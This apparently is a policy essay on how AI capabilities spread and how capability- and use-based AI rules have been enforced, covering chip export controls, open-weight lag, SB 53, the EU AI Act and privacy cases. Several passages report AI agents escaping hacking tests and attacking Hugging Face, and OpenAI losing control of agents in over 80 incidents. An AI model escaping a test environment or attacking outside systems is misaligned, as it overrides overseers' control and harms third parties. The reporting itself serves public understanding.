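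The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology and did about as well as before on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. This was more than ten times better than earlier methods, which mostly train a finished model to hide or forget what it knows. The result is strong because it addresses the main weakness of open weights, which is that people can undo safeguards added late in training.

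However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information included in a request, so a user with the right documents would get around part of the protection. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out more of the missing material from general science.

Filtering may also work less well for hacking than for biology. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, which the company announced in August 2026, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from a large body of text. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it increased this training. If a model becomes good at hacking largely by becoming good at programming, removing texts about hacking won't keep it from gaining that skill. The developer may not discover the capability until it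 tests the finished model.

Developers can also test how dangerous other people could make a model. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its researchers tried to make versions of it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They found that even these versions fell short of o3, a model OpenAI was already hosting. This is a better test than checking whether the unaltered model refuses bad requests. But it relied on the methods of 2025, and OpenAI can't take the weights back if someone finds a better method.

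A developer can also postpone release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time to test the model with vetted security partners, then published the weights under the MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their best models for hacking. Two weeks may be enough to fix some specific flaws, but Z.ai had no control over the model once the weights were public.

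The delay was Z.ai's own decision, and other developers may not wait. The White House's voluntary review of powerful models reportedly hasn't covered open ones so far, and the US government has withdrawn its export control on weights.

### How capabilities spread without anyone publishing them

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose its position as the only supplier, because the same money buys more performance each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models the performance a developer gets for i dollars as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), where fₕ gives the number of operations those dollars buy and fₐ gives the performance a model reaches when trained with that many operations. Better chips raise fₕ, and better training methods raise fₐ.

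This has two effects, according to Pilz and colleagues. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more organisations can afford it. The performance effect gives everyone a better model for the same money, including the companies that were already ahead.

Falling costs can quickly give more developers access to an existing capability. Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, while the computing needed to reach 93% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months. Together, these rates imply that the cost of reaching that accuracy fell by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or about 160 over four years. The actual cost fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200. If other capabilities became cheaper at the calculated rate, one that cost $100 million to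 train would cost about $8 million two years later.

In one example, nobody can build "Capability X" at first. Then the biggest spender can, followed by companies with moderate budgets and finally by individuals. By the time an individual can afford it, the biggest spender has moved on to something better. A developer can therefore stay ahead indefinitely and still lose control of each capability.

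A lead matters less for uses that have what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, a point beyond which a better model is no more useful. Software that recognises handwritten digits reached this point two decades ago. Matching location records to names may have a fairly low ceiling, because a police department that can already identify nearly everyone at a protest gains little from a better model. A lead is likely to matter more in hacking, where an attacker with last year's model may face a defender with this year's.

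This simplified account assumes at first that spending stays constant and that each organisation can use only the models it trains. In practice, the leading companies have increased their spending faster than others, which lengthens their lead, while published weights let people use models without paying to train them.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's own findings up to October 2026.

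| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, on GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether open models are catching up or falling further behind. In AISI's tests, they lagged by 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, and by less in mid-2026. Epoch AI's later estimate of the hacking lag is at the long end of AISI's newer range, but it comes from a different index. A model that matches another's average score may also be worse at a user's particular task.

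Open models can also cost less to run. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices, using hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the open model GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with 28 cents for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. Someone who wants to run a model at home, where no cloud company can see the work, has to wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the best models within a year.

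### How long a refusal lasts

These figures give a rough idea of what a developer achieves by turning a user away. For example, a company might release a model in January that can do a job no earlier model could, and refuse a customer who wants it for that job. A rival would release an equally good hosted model around March, an open-weight model would catch up around May, and a version would run on a home computer by the following January.

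A refusal delays the customer until another source appears that they can use and that will accept them. That takes two months if the rival accepts them, four months if the rival also refuses and they have to wait for the open-weight model, and a year if they have to run the model at home. If every company with a closed model refuses, as Amodei's race to the top would encourage, the delay lasts about as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

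The delay can be shorter than this if an older model is already good enough, in which case the refusal achieves almost nothing. That may well be true of the protest-tracking project, which mostly requires ordinary programming and data matching. The delay can be longer if the customer needs technical help, security clearances or a supplier it can sue when something goes wrong. An army usually needs all of these, so it can't just download a replacement.

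In a contest such as hacking, a developer's refusal to serve a customer can still matter after the customer finds a substitute. If the customer gets a substitute in May for the model it was refused in January, the developer may already have a better one, which the customer also has to wait for. As long as the developer keeps its lead and keeps refusing, the customer stays several months behind the people it is attacking.

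### Mythos as a test of a developer's lead

Anthropic has tried to use such a lead to give defenders a head start, much as Pilz and colleagues had recommended. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic expected that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

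By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. The head start seems to have lasted months. In October, Epoch AI judged GLM-5.3, released in August, the best open-weight model at hacking and put it level with closed models from six to seven months before its release. Those models date from early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared.

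Finding a flaw, however, doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Epoch AI also reported in October that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore use an open model to exploit flaws that defenders have already found, even if the model couldn't have found them itself.

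Anthropic's control over access was imperfect too. Unauthorised users reached Mythos through an outside contractor within two weeks of the announcement, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. Each trusted partner has employees and contractors the developer didn't choose. But Anthropic still ran the model, so it could cut off intruders it identified, which Z.ai can't do with GLM-5.3.

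### Why a government that had blacklisted Anthropic wanted Mythos

Mythos also complicates the claim that a customer can go elsewhere. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing access with Anthropic in mid-April, while the Pentagon was still excluding the company as a supply-chain risk. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) then cited two sources saying that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, already had the model. At the time, government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

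Civilian agencies also wanted Mythos. In early June, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described agencies asking for the model while the White House gave them no guidance. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, reportedly got full access at about that time (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). The model's performance explains the interest. An official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found weaknesses in classified systems, and Senator Mark Warner said it had broken into "almost all" of them within hours (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

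The agencies' interest suggests that a real lead gives a developer some bargaining power, even with a customer that has tried to punish it. But Anthropic has not publicly been shown to have used this power to win back its two limits. Agencies may have wanted Mythos for work that Anthropic had never refused. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that the NSA was using the model to attack other computer systems, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Anthropic's earlier Pentagon terms already allowed offensive cyber operations. If the report is right, the engineers may also have let Anthropic see more of how its customer used the model than it ever could on the Pentagon's closed network.

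The same lead made the government more inclined to take control. The June order covered Mythos 5 even though only a small group could use it. More than 100 security experts protested that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said many of them regularly used other models, including open ones, for security work. If they were right, the order took a useful tool from defenders and did less to stop attackers than the government hoped.

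The government also lost some of its own access. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 24 June that some NSA staff could no longer use Mythos 5. Within days, officials let Anthropic supply it to more than 100 American companies and institutions they considered trustworthy, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). Anthropic had been choosing Mythos users itself since April, but for part of June it needed the government's approval to supply them.

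CISA was reportedly using Mythos in July to look for flaws in government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). It is unclear whether the NSA staff who lost access to Mythos 5 got it back. By November, Anthropic was offering a newer version to security teams and life scientists that passed its checks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

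## The enforcement record of rules based on capability

Rules about capability look easier to enforce than rules about use, because officials can measure a chip's speed without guessing what its buyer plans to do with it. But if a customer refused by one supplier can get the same capability from another within months, a rule has to cover every supplier to make much difference. Governments controlled reactors and encryption by capability long before AI. The United States began restricting AI chips in 2022, and most of the rules on AI models are less than three years old.

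### How to judge a rule

Four measures help show whether a rule works: how long it took to impose the first penalty, how much offenders paid, whether the conduct stopped, and whether the rule lasted.

The time between a rule's adoption and its first penalty matters because AI changes quickly. If a regulator takes three years to punish its first offender, hardly anyone will still be using the models involved.

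Comparing the penalties that authorities impose with the money they collect also helps, because a court can cut a large award to a small one, as one did in WhatsApp's case against NSO Group.

The most important measure of a rule is whether the forbidden conduct stopped. It is also the hardest to apply, because smugglers hide their sales. A rule needs continued political support too, since a government can repeal it, or announce that it won't enforce it, before it has affected anyone.

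A lack of penalties is hard to interpret, as it can mean either that everyone obeyed or that nobody checked.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Most capability-based rules for models rely on training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The usual estimate is 6 × parameters (the model's weights) × training tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

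A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or FLOP, to train. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is about this size. Its training compute is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but only a little over a third of 10²⁶, the threshold American lawmakers have preferred.

| Rule | Training compute threshold | Other conditions |
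|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission can also designate smaller models |
| US reporting order, 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| US export control on weights, 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Unpublished weights only |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
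| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California's |

A fixed computing threshold covers fewer models of a given capability as training methods improve. Pilz and colleagues reported that the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months. If the same rate held for language models, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after nine months and 0.9 × 10²⁵ after eighteen, when the equally capable model would fall below the European threshold.

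DeepSeek had already reported in December 2024 that its V3 model beat the largest Llama 3.1 on most tests, although Meta had used more than ten times as much computing. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3's hacking skills. SB 53 counts the computing used in this later training towards its threshold, but not the computing a model uses while it works on an answer, which can also improve the result.

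Lawmakers know that compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability. The European Commission can change its compute threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that focusing "only on the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security.

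Compute thresholds do almost nothing to restrict uses that don't need a powerful model. Models far below either threshold could handle the protest-tracking project, for example.

### Export controls on AI chips

American controls on AI chips have the longest record. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to send the most powerful chips to China. It judges chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The need for a licence also depends on the destination, but usually not on whether the buyer wants to forecast the weather or design missiles.

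Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its chips that fell just within the limits. BIS changed the limits a year later to cover those versions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has imposed some large fines, but mostly for exports other than AI chips. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for exporting chipmaking equipment. This was the second-highest penalty in the agency's history, according to its *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). BIS has a good chance of collecting the money, since Supply Chain Dive reports that the company could lose its export privileges for three years if it doesn't pay.

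Almost every company that BIS penalised in a run of recent cases had sent goods to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, according to Kharon, a firm that sells research on sanctions. The United States had put SMIC on a trade blacklist in 2020. BIS penalised these companies mainly because of who their customer was, so the fines are weak evidence that it can enforce a limit on how powerful a chip may be.

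Smuggling prosecutions are better evidence, though they were slow to begin. In October 2025, three years after the controls began, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in one of the first cases over AI chips. Prosecutors have moved faster since then. In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said jointly that the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. They also said penalties had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export-control cases.

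The largest case concerns servers from a US manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The same month, federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

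*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes how chips are diverted to China. A front company with an innocent name, such as Janford Realtor, buys the chips legally from an American supplier. Its paperwork names a customer who never receives them, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends them on to China. The supplier may have checked its buyer properly and still not know where the chips went. AI developers that sell through resellers can likewise check the reseller and not know who ends up with their technology.

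### Whether the chips stopped reaching China

Export controls have not kept advanced AI chips from reaching China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is mostly press reports, online listings and traders' claims. A CBS News investigation in November 2026 found that advanced Nvidia chips were still reaching Chinese-linked firms. Some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold them to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

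Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad instead of smuggling chips, because the controls covered chip shipments but not remote access. The best-known example, described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China.

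The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. In November 2026 the two departments were still promising to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". By then the affair had damaged Nvidia more than any fine, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

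The controls probably still slowed Chinese developers. Smuggled chips cost more and are harder to repair, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. A delay is useful if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but much less so if the aim is to keep China from getting a particular capability, since DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had made to fit within the limits.

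### A rule that presidents keep changing

The chip controls remain in place, but companies have struggled to predict what the controls would forbid a few months later. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. It let sales resume in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share. Because a company can get past the limit by sharing its revenue, the limit looks more like a tariff than a security rule.

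In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and linked data centres count together towards it. The rule also requires licences for many sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

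Extending export rules to rented chips closes a large gap, but smugglers who bought chips through front companies can rent them the same way. Exporters also have less reason to ask customers awkward questions when their liability depends on what they know.

Politics slowed enforcement as well as changing the rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The tension also shows in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed its release.

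CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that the government has cut back on compliance training for companies while raising penalties. Higher fines may deter large firms, which have assets to lose, more than front companies that exist for a few months.

### Two American rules that ended without a penalty

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, how they protected its weights, and the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, the same law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but never finalized it. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025.

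Few models, if any, had passed the threshold by then, and there is no public record of a penalty, so the order provides little evidence of whether developers would have complied with a lasting rule. Its revocation shows how easily a president can revoke a rule that Congress never passed.

The export control on weights lasted an even shorter time. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, part of which required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The rule exempted published weights, since a licence can't restrict something that anyone can download. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights and most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

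The control on sending powerful models abroad was never enforced, so no company ever had to apply for a licence under it. A government that wanted to stop a developer from exporting such a model would have had to use another law, as the Trump administration did with its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a softer bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

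The first public accusation under California's SB 53 came in February, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by the way it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). There is no public sign that California has imposed a penalty under the law.

A harder case came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks to measure their full ability. It did not connect the attack to its test until days after Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion.

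KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about its cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI's models were powerful enough to fall under SB 53, but the law covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Legislators had softened the bill to overcome industry opposition, which may have weakened the law in practice. In August, OpenAI asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

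New York's RAISE Act has no enforcement record because it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the state will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Trump also ordered the Justice Department that December to challenge state AI laws in court, so his administration may still challenge both RAISE and SB 53.

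### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance law, rather than the state's new AI law.

California's lawsuit argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A company spokesman replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered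 changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Part of the complaint resembles SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, in that the state alleges OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The Unfair Competition Law also bans any "unlawful" business practice, so plaintiffs can use it to sue over a breach of another statute. But neither of the laws on the title page depends on how capable a model is, and California could use both against a chemical company that lied about its leaks.

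The suit therefore doesn't belong in the record of capability-based rules. It concerns OpenAI's own conduct, although in its internal tests rather than as a supplier.

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be only $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The court orders would probably matter more than the penalty, because they could govern how OpenAI tests its next model.

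California quickly sued OpenAI, about four months after the attack. It had served the company a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). If that is true, even a state with legal powers to demand documents has had trouble learning what happened in a developer's tests.

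### Europe's new powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models above the compute threshold must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect those models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $30 billion in annual sales could owe $900 million, which is 900 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

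The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers. In October its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Formal investigations could begin as early as December. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers on 6 December.

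Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened, as Constantin explains in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. But it also requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks from development as well as use. The exemption also seems less likely to apply to models that customers could already buy. KQED reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

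If the exemption covers these tests, the EU would have strong powers over models on sale but little say over a developer's most dangerous experiments. The compute threshold identified the right companies, but the law, like SB 53, would limit what the authorities could do about them before a product reaches the market.

### Proposals without a record

Three proposals in Congress would give the US government more power over frontier models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none was law on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion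 draft, goes furthest by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Parts of it overlap with Amodei's proposals.

OpenAI has suggested a different measure of capability. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would track progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is roughly equivalent to choosing the next token from 10 equally likely options, so a lower number means better prediction.

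Perplexity has one advantage over training compute, because it measures how well the finished model predicts text. A developer that trained an equally good predictor with half the compute would get the same score. But Kaplan replied in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. A developer could then make its model much better at hacking without changing how well it predicts text.

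## The enforcement record of rules based on use, and how the two compare

A rule on use, unlike a compute threshold, can forbid the protest-tracking project whichever model it uses. Some rules on use are new laws about AI, while others are older laws on privacy or unfair business that authorities have applied to AI. The older laws may predate the technology by decades, so for them it makes more sense to measure the time to a first penalty from when the conduct became public.

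### Europe's banned practices

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI. Employers can't use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances, such as a search for a missing person. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum percentage for developers of general-purpose models.

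No authority is publicly known to have fined anyone under these bans. National authorities couldn't impose fines until August 2025, and many governments missed that month's deadline for naming them. The European Commission's powers over banned practices began a year later, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The bans had been law for 20 months when Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described that first test, which concerned OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped agents.

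Hungary came close to testing the AI Act's bans. In March 2025 its parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at prohibited gatherings, which the government intended to include Budapest's Pride march. Civil rights groups argued that this broke the Act, but the relevant ban covers only live identification, and it was unclear whether software that checks photographs soon afterwards counts as live. The march went ahead with a huge crowd, and police said they would not punish those who attended. Nobody seems to have enforced the Act against Hungary, though this was the nearest European equivalent of the protest-tracking project.

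The bans may still have changed what companies do, but a firm that drops a plan to buy emotion-reading software has no reason to announce it.

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Suppliers will have to check these systems for errors and bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. The European Parliament and national governments agreed to a delay in May 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* reports that most of these duties will now start in December 2027. Europe's main rules on ordinary uses of AI will therefore have no enforcement record until at least 2028.

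### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, built a search engine for faces from billions of photos it copied from websites. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of that person, often with a name. The New York Times revealed the scale of the business in January 2020.

European privacy regulators acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, which is older than the AI Act. Between 2022 and 2024, Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million. France added €5.2 million when Clearview ignored its order. The fines total about €96 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company says it has no office or customers in the EU and that European law doesn't apply to it. Britain fined it £7.5 million in 2022 but lost in a tribunal the next year because Clearview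 served only foreign police. Britain won back its authority over the company in October 2025.

Clearview's database grew from about 3 billion photos in 2020 to more than 30 billion by 2024. European regulators had more success with Clearview's users than with the company. In 2021 Sweden fined its police authority about €250,000 because officers had used the service without permission, and the police could not ignore that decision the way Clearview ignored the decisions against it.

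Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face scans, and lets individuals sue. In May 2022 Clearview settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. It agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies nationwide, and to deny Illinois government agencies, including the police, access to it for five years.

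A separate group of lawsuits ended in March 2025, when a judge approved a settlement. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the people whose faces it had collected received a claim on 23% of the company, a share then worth about $52 million. More than 20 state attorneys general objected. One problem is that the victims will get more money if Clearview finds more customers for their photos.

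Illinois achieved more than Europe mainly because Clearview is an American company and has to obey American courts. But the settlement left Clearview's main business intact, since federal agencies and police forces outside Illinois could still buy the service.

### Rite Aid

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair business practices without an AI-specific law. Its best-known facial recognition case was against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used cameras in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of past shoplifting. The system often matched the wrong person. In one five-day period, it produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, all for the same image. Staff followed innocent customers, searched some of them and called the police on others. The FTC found that false matches were more common in Black and Asian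 neighbourhoods.

Rite Aid stopped using the system in 2020, while Reuters was investigating it. In December 2023, an FTC order banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any software built from them, but it paid no fine. It closed its last shops in October 2025, about three years before the ban was due to end.

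The order probably did more to warn other retailers than to restrain Rite Aid. The case also shows how long an ordinary company can misuse software before anyone intervenes. Rite Aid had the system for eight years, its customers had no way to know why staff were following them, and journalists ended the practice before the regulator did.

### Hiring in New York and Colorado

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on software to choose between applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the software. Fines start at $500.

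In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city enforced this law. The responsible department had received two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one that seemed to break the law. DiNapoli's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the right department.

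Better staff would not fix everything, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them and so don't complain. The law also applies only if the software largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found that only 18 had published an audit. Some of the rest were breaking the law and others had decided that it didn't cover them, but an outsider can't tell which.

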